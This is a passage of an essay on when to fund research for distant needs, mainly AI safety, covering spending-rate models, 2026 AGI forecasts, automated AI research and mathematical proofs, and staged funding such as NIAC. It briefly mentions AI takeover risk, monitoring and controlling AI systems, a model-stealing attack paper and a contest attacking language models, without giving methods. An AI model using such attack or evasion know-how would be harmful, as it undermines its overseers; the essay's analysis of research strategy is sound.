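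The amount of money also matters because of the S-shape. In one run, the chance of success was 32% with the existing budget, 9% with a tenth of it and 67% with ten times as much. The richer funder also spent a larger share of its money each year. A higher discount rate or more slowly diminishing returns also favoured faster spending, as did assuming that research must proceed step by step or that it divides easily among many people. Cook and Corlouer had expected faster spending to be best for work that divides easily, but couldn't yet explain why faster spending was also best for step-by-step research.

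They also tried adding a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that lets the funder spend quickly. A six-month warning in which the funder could spend a tenth of the money improved the result by 36%. Spending more beforehand was still better, perhaps because they assumed that existing research makes last-minute research more productive.

Choosing the right spending rate matters much more if AGI is close. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best plan improved the result by 39% when the median AGI date was 2030 and the problem was of medium difficulty, but by less than 2% when the median date was 2050 and the problem was hard.

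An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives much lower spending rates. If the median date for AGI is 2050, its funder never spends more than about 3% a year, and if the median is ten years away, the rate peaks at 5%. One difference is that this funder values any money left after AGI arrives. In a draft that left this out, the funder spent far more, and sometimes everything. Cook and Corlouer's funder places no value on leftover money, so their high rates suit a fund that works only on AI safety, not a foundation with other causes.

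The later results were also less extreme. When Cook allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% after. These figures come from only a few simulated cases, but they are probably more useful than the 35%, which holds only if the assumed date and difficulty are both right.

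*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* leaves out research that others would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer think is its biggest omission. If others do a lot of it, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The paper also assumes that the funder can't delay AGI, that AI doesn't speed up safety research and that returns to spending stay the same from year to year. Cook says he thought about each of the model's 40 or so inputs for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer. One reader thought the 2% discount for other catastrophes was far too high, and a lower one would favour slower spending.

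One input was soon out of date. Cook counted $32.3 billion as committed to effective altruism, but $17 billion of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Cook had inferred that the community's money was growing by about 20% a year. Without that fortune, the same calculation gives about 7%. But Cook and Corlouer had already tried a growth rate of 5% and found that the funder should spend more slowly than in their main case, though still faster than the community was spending.

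### The models with forecasts from 2026

Eleven of Cotton-Barratt's twenty early years have passed, so his probabilities are out of date as well. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave new forecasts for an "automated coder", meaning AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also included a forecast from Brendan Halstead, who gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

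Other forecasters expect AGI to take decades longer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the panel saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts put the chance of agreement at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. An automated coder only has to replace programmers. The institute's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lifland and colleagues also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

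To rerun Cotton-Barratt's calculation from 2026, S becomes arrival by 2046 and L arrival between then and about the end of the century. If the panel's probability rises evenly between 2039 and 2050, S has about a 33% chance and L about 47%, a ratio of 0.69. For Halstead's automated coder, the ratio is at least 4, since no more than 20% is left for later dates. The table keeps Cotton-Barratt's other medians:

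| Source of the probabilities | S to L | Value of S to L, unit adds only itself | Value of S to L, growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 0.69 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Halstead's automated coder, 2026 | At least 4 | At least 60 | At least 12 |

Even with the later of the two forecasts, both models now favour the early case. The growth model's result is less secure than the other's, because it still assumes that L has received three times as much work as S. If that ratio has fallen below about 1.4 since 2015, that model favours L again under the panel's probabilities. In the other model, with the panel's probabilities and the old estimate of relevance, extra work on S is worth more as long as L will receive about as many resources as S in total, or more.

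The choice of forecast still makes a sixfold difference, and there is no decisive way to choose. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had been among the most cautious. AI experts had also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, though forecasting 18 months correctly doesn't show that someone can predict when AGI will arrive.

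Forecasters can also revise their views quickly. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, but by the following autumn expected it in two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Forecasts from explicit models still depend on judgement. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues guessed that the biggest remaining reason their dates differed, beyond the model's inputs, was a "pure vibes-level difference".

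A funder who can't choose between the forecasts should average their probabilities rather than their dates. Preparing for 2040, the average of 2030 and 2050, would leave the funder unready in many of the futures that the early forecasters expect. Giving equal weight to the panel's probabilities and Halstead's raises the ratio of S to L to about 1.7.

The new dates also change how to read Cook and Corlouer's rates. A 2050 median is now 24 years away, between their two longer cases of 18 and 28 years, which suggests a rate of roughly 10–12% a year at medium difficulty. A 2030 median is now four years away instead of eight. They didn't model a median that close, so their 30% rate for the eight-year case can't be assumed to apply.

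### Who should prepare for which date

Cotton-Barratt's formula assumes that success is equally valuable whenever it comes and that all resources are interchangeable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions both assumptions. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045, setting aside how likely each is.

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world is otherwise in good shape. Forethought's two estimators put the value of a future without a takeover about 30–50% higher if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Work aimed at the 2027 case would therefore have to reduce the risk by 30–50% more than work aimed at the 2035 case to be equally valuable. The estimators put little trust in these figures, and say they could easily have favoured the early date on another day.

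Forethought's advice on dividing the work is more convincing. It says experienced researchers who can start immediately should prepare for the earlier dates. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because it would be hard to start projects, train people and spend tens of billions of dollars well in only a year or two. Forethought favours still later dates for people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI.

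### Betting on the late case

Some people think AGI will probably arrive soon but prepare for a late arrival anyway, because they believe nothing useful can be done in the short time left. If they are right, all the effort should go to preparing for a late arrival, even if the chance of an early one is 90%.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, with his 2015 medians, extra work on L is worth more than extra work on S only if current work is less than 45% as relevant to S as it is to L. With the panel's 2026 probabilities, that threshold is about 14%. None of his five colleagues put the relative relevance below 50%, and three thought current work was more relevant to S, since people know more about AI that is close.

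But a defender of the bet can reject the model's assumption about returns. Cotton-Barratt assumes that extra work is most valuable when people have done least. On Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve, extra work is worth very little until preparedness reaches the steep part. A problem might be so far from a solution that a few more years of work would make no difference, while thirty years would.

Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of arriving early and a 30% chance of arriving late, and that the work would have a 50% chance of success by the late date. If its chance of success by the early date would be only 1%, an extra unit of preparedness for the late case is worth about eleven times as much as one for the early case, and betting on the late case is right. If the early chance would be 10%, the two are worth nearly the same. A funder who thinks the early chance is equally likely to be 1% or 20%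 should value preparation for the early case about four-fifths as much as preparation for the late one. Betting on the late case therefore requires confidence that the early case is close to hopeless, as well as doubt about whether the work will succeed.

Cook and Corlouer found that when AGI was likely to come soon, saving for a late arrival was only occasionally best. In one case where saving was best, the median arrival was 2030, but the chance of success if AGI arrived at once was only 0.1%. For saving to be best, success also had to become much more likely at a level of preparedness the funder could reach within a few decades. Other catastrophes had to be unlikely, and influence had to be either unimportant or not much more expensive later.

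Cook and Corlouer also found cases that favor the opposite bet, spending quickly even though the median arrival is 2050. This happens when research can't make up for a lack of influence, and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes too expensive. They want more study of this bet because the chance to make it will pass.

The two bets also differ in what remains if they fail. Forethought points out that people who prepare for an early arrival build a research community, which can move on to other problems if AGI comes later. Money saved for a late arrival may be almost useless if AGI comes before anyone has time to spend it.

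## Does the prospect of automated research lower or raise the value of early human work?

Every plan so far for meeting a distant need has relied on people to do the research, whether they start now or later. If AI systems could do it instead, a funder might only have to save the money and request the theory when engineers need it. Some researchers conclude that much early work is already poor value. Others think early work becomes more valuable, because people will have to tell AI systems which questions matter and judge the answers.

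### Research on demand

The economist Joshua Gans makes the most general case for waiting in *What will AI do to (p)research?* He writes that most academic research is done before anyone has a use for it. An academic picks a problem that somebody might care about one day, works on it for a long time and publishes the result after peer review. Somebody with a practical problem may find it years later, though most results never reach such a reader. Gans calls this "presearch" and thinks it exists because doing research costs far more than searching for existing research. If AI makes research cheap enough, people can wait until they need an answer and then ask for it.

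Suppose a result takes 100 units of work to produce and 1 to look up, and five people will need it. Producing it once and looking it up five times takes 105 units, while repeating the research for each person takes 500. If AI reduces the research to 0.5 units, the totals become 5.5 and 2.5, so repeating the research takes less work.

The funder's theory is a different case, because at most one group of engineers will need it and there is a 50% chance that nobody will. On cost alone, waiting would be better even without AI. The reason to write the theory early is that the work might take too long once the engineers need it. AI therefore weakens the case for early work mainly by shortening the research, perhaps from five years to five weeks. Gans limits his claim to knowledge that AI can physically produce on demand, so it does not cover the forester's forty years of tree growth.

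Gans tested the idea on a blog post he had written in 2008, which argued that nobody would profit from inventing a time machine because later travellers would get to every opportunity first. In December 2024 he discussed the post with o1-pro, an OpenAI model, and asked it to prove that time travellers couldn't beat the stock market either. He had an essentially correct proof in five minutes and a draft paper in about an hour. *Economics Letters* accepted the paper after one round of review.

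One short paper on a whimsical subject is a weak test, and Gans's later experience was less encouraging. According to *More on vibe researching* (2026), he was finishing more low-quality ideas because it had become so easy to continue, and he didn't realise they were insignificant until outside referees told him. He had also expected some presearch to still be worth doing.

Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, gives early discoveries a larger role. In this formal model, questions lie along a line and similar questions have similar answers. If researchers know the answers at both ends of a gap of length X, the uncertainty about a question at distance d from one end is

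d(X − d) ÷ X

Uncertainty is largest in the middle of the gap between two known answers. People act on a guess only if its uncertainty is within some limit. If the limit is 5, they can act on every question in a gap of 20, but on only about 29% of the questions in a gap of 40. A single discovery in the middle of the larger gap splits it into two gaps of 20, so people can then act on every question in it.

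In this model, AI answers perfectly within a certain distance of what people already know, but not beyond it. For example, it can predict a drug's effect at 30 mg from results at 10 and 50, but not at 100. Scientists ignore a weak AI tool. If the tool is moderately capable, they may choose less ambitious questions so that their discoveries fit its range. Only a very capable tool leads them to more novel questions, and each discovery then lets AI answer the questions between it and existing knowledge.

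The model and the blog post imply opposite answers because they assume different things about AI. If AI can only fill gaps, people have to make the distant discoveries, and making them early can be valuable. If AI can do original research, work done as a stepping stone to later research loses much of its value. AI's results in mathematics since 2025 make the first assumption look doubtful, at least in that field.

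### Delaying the engineering

Daniel Paleka, who works on AI safety, made a New Year's resolution for 2025 not to work on a larger project without a clear reason to do it now. Like the astronomers who considered waiting for a faster computer, he expected later projects to overtake earlier ones. AI was making programming much faster but had improved less at coming up with ideas, so the projects to postpone were the ones that were mostly engineering.

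He suggested assuming that coding time halves every year. A project that now needs 1,000 hours of coding and 200 of thinking would then take 450 hours in two years, instead of 1,200. One that needs 100 hours of coding and 1,100 of thinking would still take 1,125.

Paleka then audited five papers he had contributed to in 2024. He thought three were well timed. The first revealed a way to steal part of a commercial language model, a weakness people should know about at once. The second was a survey of open problems that other researchers could refer to. The third, on how language models refuse requests, had led to useful work by others.

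The other two had taken a lot of engineering. One described a contest in attacking and defending language models. The team had to build a platform for it, and the models were soon out of date. The other was a 56-page paper on checking AI forecasters for consistency. He thought a quick 15-page paper might have been better, because good AI forecasters didn't exist yet. He judged overall that half the papers were mistimed, though his notes clearly fault only these two.

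This is one person's judgement of his own work, made very soon afterwards. The audit also leaves out other reasons a paper might make no difference. For example, another group had independently done much of the model-stealing work and published it a week later, so even a well-timed paper may have had little counterfactual value.

Paleka would still start immediately on research that removes an obstacle for other people or builds lasting skills. He would also start immediately on tests of current AI systems that could influence policy, because ideas take time to spread. One reader worried that his reasoning encourages people to save their effort for the period just before AI becomes too powerful to control, and that they might misjudge the date and start too late.

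The prospect of automated research can also make people hurry. According to Quanta Magazine, a mathematician named van Doorn reasoned in 2025 that he was still better at mathematics than AI but might not be for long, so he should finish his projects while they could still be his own. That November he shared progress on a question Paul Erdős had posed in 1981. Wanting the work to be his own is a good reason for a mathematician to hurry, but it doesn't give a funder much reason to pay for the work if AI would soon have produced the same result.

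### Giving AI systems a direction

Theory needs little coding, so Paleka's argument gives little reason to delay it. Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even theory with no hope of becoming practical for decades can be worth doing when AI is close. AI systems that take over research will need something to work on. If people have already explored a direction, they can tell the systems to pursue it. Otherwise, they have to rely more on the systems' own judgement.

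On Nesov's view, even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can serve as instructions for AI systems. People can direct those systems better when they understand the subject better, so any progress helps, even in the last months before AI takes over the research. His argument doesn't depend on the possibility that advanced AI arrives late. He has in mind decision theory and the theory of idealised agents, the kind of work MIRI did, more than research on language models, which may be useful soon anyway.

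The argument matters most for threshold problems, because AI systems could finish a half-solution that the researchers leave behind.

In reply to Nesov, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing. But he thought short timelines make such work less useful, "probably by a factor of 10", though he gave no calculation. That reduction would lower the expected value of the funder's theory from 60 to 6, a third of the improvement's 18.

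The reduction applies only if AI arrives soon. If there is a 40% chance of that, the theory is still worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 60, or about 38. David Manheim supported Nesov on similar grounds. He thought people were treating their most likely scenario as certain, and so undervaluing research that would matter a lot in other scenarios. Even if a rough version of human-level AI arrives soon, far more capable systems might take much longer.

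Charbel-Raphaël's main concern was that, if only a few years are left, theorists could be using their time to test existing systems or work on policy instead. He also suspected motivated reasoning, because the argument suits theorists who would otherwise have to change subject. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

A wrong theory might also do harm, because AI systems could build on its mistakes. Charbel-Raphaël would rather give them less but better guidance, perhaps about how to do research or verify results. A system that can recognise a dead end would waste only some computing time on a wrong theory. The danger is greatest with systems that can do a lot of research but can't judge it.

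Even a good research direction won't help unless somebody tells the AI systems to follow it. In a discussion of handing research over to AI, one commenter argued that a company's AI systems are unlikely to pursue an agenda that its leaders don't respect, so theorists should put much of their effort into gaining credibility. Another replied that theorists could direct the systems themselves as long as one leading company sold access to its best models. The first commenter answered that the companies would still have far more computing power and might keep most of it for their own research.

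Some evidence from 2026 supports the first commenter. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October but had still not made the model that produced them public by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). At Anthropic, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* A theorist who wants some of that computing power has to persuade people inside the company.

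### Adding and multiplying

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, describes two ways human and AI work might combine. In the additive model, a problem takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people supervise AI systems much as professors supervise students, and the amount of useful research depends on how well the supervisors understand the subject.

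Suppose people have done 50 units of work on a problem and could do 10 more before AI takes over the research. In the additive model, AI contributes 500 units however much people have done. In the multiplicative model, each unit of human work gives people the understanding to direct 10 units of useful AI research.

| | Total after 50 units of human work | After 60 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
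| Additive | 550 | 560 | 10 |
| Multiplicative | 500 | 600 | 100 |

If the problem takes 600 units to solve, the extra human work is enough in the multiplicative model but falls 40 units short in the additive one. Gietelink Oldenziel estimates that human understanding gives about a tenfold benefit, but he calls both models highly simplified.

The multiplicative model counts only the understanding that people still have when AI takes over the research. A researcher who spent five years on the funder's theory and then retired would add only what others had learned from her. The model also implies that AI would achieve nothing if people knew nothing, which can't be right for a system able to learn the subject by itself.

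AI also multiplies misunderstandings. One commenter described language models as multiplying a person's competence, which may be negative. He could get useful answers from them only on subjects he almost knew already, because there he could recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic similarly found that its AI coding tool did more good work for people who brought more understanding to the task. But people who know more may also set more suitable tasks, and writing code with today's tools may differ from supervising research with later ones.

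Another commenter doubted that supervision would hold AI back for long, and argued that a theorist can do more for her own problem, and everyone else's, by finding ways to monitor and control AI systems so that people can safely use more powerful ones. The reply was that nobody can scientifically measure the chance that a system will cause a catastrophe, and that learning to do so would itself take fundamental research.

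The discussion also produced advice to work first on problems that will be hard to speed up with AI, such as very conceptual ones, and on problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones AI can speed up. For a distant agenda, this could mean spending the early years turning a vague worry into precise questions and leaving the answers for later. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* adds that AI makes problems easier without making them less important, so people should choose them by importance. It also argues that the people already working on a problem are the ones who discover when it has become solvable.

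### Choosing the questions

To replace early human work, AI systems would have to choose a useful question, produce an answer that people can check, and do so while there is still time to use it. Suppose early work halves the chance of failure in the choosing and the checking but doesn't affect the time available. With invented figures:

| | Useful question | Checkable answer | Enough time | Success without early work | With early work |
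|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs much help | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% | 45% |
| AI needs little help | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| AI needs much help, little time | 50% | 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 5.6% |

Early work adds 25 percentage points when AI needs a lot of help, about 7 when it needs little, and 3 when there is hardly any time. Early work is therefore most valuable if AI systems can do research before they can reliably choose what to research and check the results.

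The AI companies' own figures for 2026 roughly fit that description. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every human working day. But people set the research priorities, and high-level planning was still a minimal share of the AI systems' output. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

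Anthropic published a different measure the same month. Its index runs from 0, where AI is not involved, to 5, where AI works alone. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that 26% of the company's AI research and development had reached level 4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. None had reached level 5, at which a system would also identify the problem and decide what to do about it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded.

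AI has improved at the smaller choices in research, such as what to do next. Anthropic compared the next steps that people took in research sessions with the steps its models would have taken. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. But a person had already chosen each session's topic, and people were still better at deciding which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

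Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can answer hard questions. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took about three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each group answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. The model may have solved others that OpenAI thought too minor to publish, but a funder who needs a particular theorem still can't count on the model to prove it.

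The release supports both sides. Many of the problems were long-standing questions, so mathematicians had prepared directions for AI to follow, much as Nesov recommends. But anyone who spent the past decade on one of those proofs only to get the answer could have waited, as Gans suggests. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed certain questions itself, because those questions were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If those mathematicians are right, people are already becoming less necessary for choosing the questions.

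It is also unclear how much the model relied on earlier human work. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, before OpenAI published a solution in September. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that they alleged OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

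### Checking the answers

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, after someone found a sign error in a proof, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company also revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but that some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

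Mathematics should be the easiest field to check, because a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. About 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts had such a proof. People have to read the papers to check the rest, and some experts could not understand the ones they tried. At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need about 28 years to read all 722.

A formal check can also leave doubt about what it has verified. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution. In late October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. It withheld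 the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it.

In November the physicists released the Lean code with their own assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, objects that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the problem excludes. The computer can confirm that the proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether it answers the question they asked. With the funder's theory, too, Lean could show that a design is safe under certain assumptions, but not that the real machine satisfies them.

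People who already know the subject are best placed to make such judgements, which is a reason to train some people early. AI may reduce the need for this training too. Within hours of the Yang–Mills release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of the proof. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced the results of about 20% of published papers on one test in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. But rerunning a study's code shows only that the code gives the reported result, not that the researchers asked the right question.

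Slow checking also limits how much AI can speed up a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026. If choosing and checking take up a fifth of a project, the project can finish at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly.

### Time to use the answers

Even correct answers can come too late if adopting them takes years. In the encryption example, NIST should have started 24 years before a code-breaking quantum computer arrived, to allow eight years for research, six for migration and ten during which data had to stay secret. If AI had cut the research to one year, NIST would still have needed to start 17 years ahead. AI might not have shortened the research that much, since the eight years were partly meant to give people time to attack the candidate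 algorithms.

The funder's theory is better suited to waiting. Engineers are expected to need it in about forty years, so there could still be enough time to develop it even if AI takes decades to learn to do such research.

Theory on aligning AI can wait much less safely for automated research, because the progress that would let AI systems finish the theory also makes them more dangerous. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system can complete the theory but is already too capable to trust without it, nobody can safely rely on its answer. An earlier system might be safer, but would need more help from people.

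A slowdown in AI development would leave more time to check and use the results. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown in September, along with mandatory safety rules. The time gained would depend on what the slowdown covered. In August OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced model, Astra, for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for experiments with that class of model fell by 59%, but increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

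## How can an agenda be judged before any of its results are used?

A funder who starts an agenda today has to decide within a few years whether to keep paying for it, long before anyone can use the full result. The evidence by then is indirect. Funders count citations, ask experts, check whether the researchers have reached their milestones, and look for other researchers building on the work. Any of these measures can favor an agenda that turns out to be useless or count against one that turns out to matter a great deal.

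### What funders measure instead

Citations are easy to count, but the number depends on how many people work on the subject now, and very few may be working on a problem that nobody will face for forty years. Researchers can also raise the count by citing themselves and their friends or by splitting one result into several papers. Switching to a fashionable question to get more citations does more damage, because the funder no longer gets the research it chose.

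Experts can judge work that nobody has cited yet, but they are better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. In a small field, the only people who understand an agenda may be its authors' collaborators or rivals. Averaging reviewers' scores also hides disagreement. If four reviewers give one agenda 5, 5, 5 and 5 and another 1, 1, 9 and 9, both average 5, but only the second might be extraordinary. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader) found that scientists prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree more, and that those who know the subject best are the most enthusiastic. Adding this preference to a review process like the NIH's would change marginal funding decisions for 10% of projects. These findings show what scientists would choose to fund, but not whether the disputed projects turn out better.

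A milestone shows whether a team did what it promised. The team usually writes its own milestones, so it can promise something it has nearly finished. A milestone is much more informative if the team could plausibly miss it and would change its plans if it did.

Governments rely on milestones for nearly all their long-term plans. *A practical guide to long-term planning*, by someone who advises British officials, says these plans usually have a broad aim, a target 10 to 30 years ahead, more detailed targets a few years ahead, and then immediate steps. Britain's aim of net zero emissions by 2050 comes with carbon budgets set 5 to 15 years ahead. Milestones work well for emissions because anyone can measure how far they have fallen, but there is no way to measure how much of an unfinished theory remains. The guide also describes adaptive plans, such as the one for managing flood risk in the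 Thames Estuary until 2100, in which planners allow for changes from the start and monitor for events that should trigger them. Adaptive plans suit research better because a funder can say in advance which findings would change the plan without predicting when they will come.

Use by other researchers is the closest thing to practical use, because building on a result takes effort. But a small group can build on its own members' results for decades without producing anything an outsider wants. Outsiders may also borrow an agenda's vocabulary and ignore its results. A funder can ask the supposed users what they would have to change if a result were wrong, since those who would change nothing aren't really using it.

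Outsiders who try to break a result can provide a better test than any of these. Many outsiders tried to break the systems that cryptographers proposed in preparation for quantum computers, and they could build a reputation by succeeding. In other fields, a funder may have to pay someone to look for flaws.

### Paying for the right to continue

Because the early evidence is weak, a funder can pay in stages instead of staking the whole budget on it. The first payment buys an option, which is the right to pay for the rest later without having to.

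Suppose a project costs 10 now and 90 later, and has a 20% chance of being worth 300. A funder who commits to all of it spends 100 for an expected benefit of 60, and so loses 40 on average. Now suppose the first stage reveals whether the project will succeed. The funder pays the other 90 only if it will, and the expected gain is

0.2 × (300 − 90) − 10 = 32

The project is the same in both cases. The difference of 72 comes from an 80% chance of saving 90.

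In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf apply this reasoning to new companies. They argue that nobody can learn the potential of a very early technology except through a series of investments. This experimentation is particularly valuable for start-ups because most fail completely and a few succeed enormously.

First stages rarely give such a clear answer. Suppose the funder gets a good or bad sign that is right with the same probability whether or not the project would succeed, and continues only after a good one:

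| How often the sign is right | Chance of a good sign | Chance of success after a good sign | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 100% | 32 |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 21 |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 9 |
| 70% | 38% | 37% | −2 |

There are four bad projects for every good one, so even if a sign is right 80% of the time, half the projects that pass would still fail. If it is right less than about 72% of the time, the funder shouldn't pay for even the first stage.

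The strictness of the test should depend on how rare success is. In this example, letting through a tenth of the bad projects costs 7.2 on average, while stopping a tenth of the good ones costs 4.2, so the funder should worry more about bad projects that pass. If the project instead had a 2% chance of being worth 6,000, those costs would be 8.8 and 11.8, and the funder should worry more about stopping a good one. Supporters of distant agendas often claim that theirs offers this kind of rare but large payoff, and if they are right, a strict early test is a mistake.

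The funder also learns more from an early stage about whether the research will succeed than about whether anyone will need it. Suppose the 20% combines a 40% chance that the research succeeds with a 50% chance that the need arises, and that the first stage settles only whether the research succeeds. After good news, the project is worth 150 on average and costs another 90, so starting has an expected gain of 0.4 × 60 − 10, or 14. If the chances are instead 80% for the research and 25% for the need, the project is worth only 75 on average after good news, which is less than the remaining cost. The funder would stop whatever it learned from the first stage, so it should not start unless there will be news about the need before the second payment is due. For a distant agenda, it can be worth delaying the expensive stage until that news arrives.

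Somebody also has to be willing to pay the 90 for the second stage. If the first stage is perfectly informative but there is only a 60% chance that this money will be available, the expected gain falls from 32 to 15. If the chance is below 24%, starting isn't worthwhile. Decisions to continue can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the research. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) points out that a few investors often decide a new idea's fate before it has had a chance to compete in a market, and that poor incentives and coordination affect their decisions. Public funders have similar problems. The official who approved an agenda may not want to admit that it has failed, and a successor may want to cancel it to make room for something new.

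### How DARPA and NASA choose

DARPA, the US military's agency for ambitious research, assesses every proposed programme with eight questions written by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. Under these questions, listed in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, researchers must explain without jargon what they are trying to do, how it is done today and where that falls short, and what is new in their approach and why it should work. They must also say who cares, what the risks are, how much the work will cost, how long it will take, and what the "mid-term and final 'exams'" will be.

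The exams make staged funding possible because researchers have to say in advance what would count as failure. But the list is incomplete for judging a distant agenda, because it covers how long the work will take but not when anyone will need the result or who else would do the work. A team could answer all eight questions well and still finish a method thirty years before anyone needs it, even though others would have developed it in time.

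The US space agency NASA has a programme for concepts that generally lie ten or more years ahead, called NASA Innovative Advanced Concepts, or NIAC. Turner, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *NASA Innovative Advanced Concepts (NIAC) Program*, describe its three stages. The table gives its awards from 2011 to May 2025:

| Stage | Purpose | Limit per award | Awards | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
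| I | Nine months to see whether the idea is viable | $175,000 | 229 | $26 million |
| II | Up to two years on the main obstacles | $600,000 | 94 | $45 million |
| III | Up to two years to hand the idea to a user | $2 million | 6 | $12 million |

NIAC spent about $83 million in all. Funding all 229 concepts through all three stages at the average amounts would have cost about $594 million, or seven times as much. NIAC's first-stage awards are still small; NASA made 18 in 2026, worth $3.2 million in total.

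NIAC applicants have to test their idea in one specific mission. Someone proposing a new form of space transport, for example, has to work out the mass of the whole vehicle and its payload for a named destination. A general list of missions that might benefit is not enough. NIAC also rejects proposals that are merely the next step in existing work, repeat earlier studies, conflict with known physics without a plausible defence, or have no reasonable path to being built. In 2019, innovation and technical approach each counted for 30% of the first-stage score, and the mission for 20% (Turner, Derleth and colleagues, 2019, *NIAC*).

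Requiring a mission helps expose vague claims of usefulness, because a reviewer can check the numbers. It is weaker evidence that anyone will want the concept, since the mission can be hypothetical. NIAC examines demand more closely as the awards get larger. Halfway through the second and third stages, researchers must show progress to receive the next year's money, and NIAC invites possible users to the review. For a third-stage award, applicants need a realistic plan for handing the concept over, and ideally a partner willing to pay. In 2023 NIAC made no third-stage award because none of the proposals focused enough on the handover.

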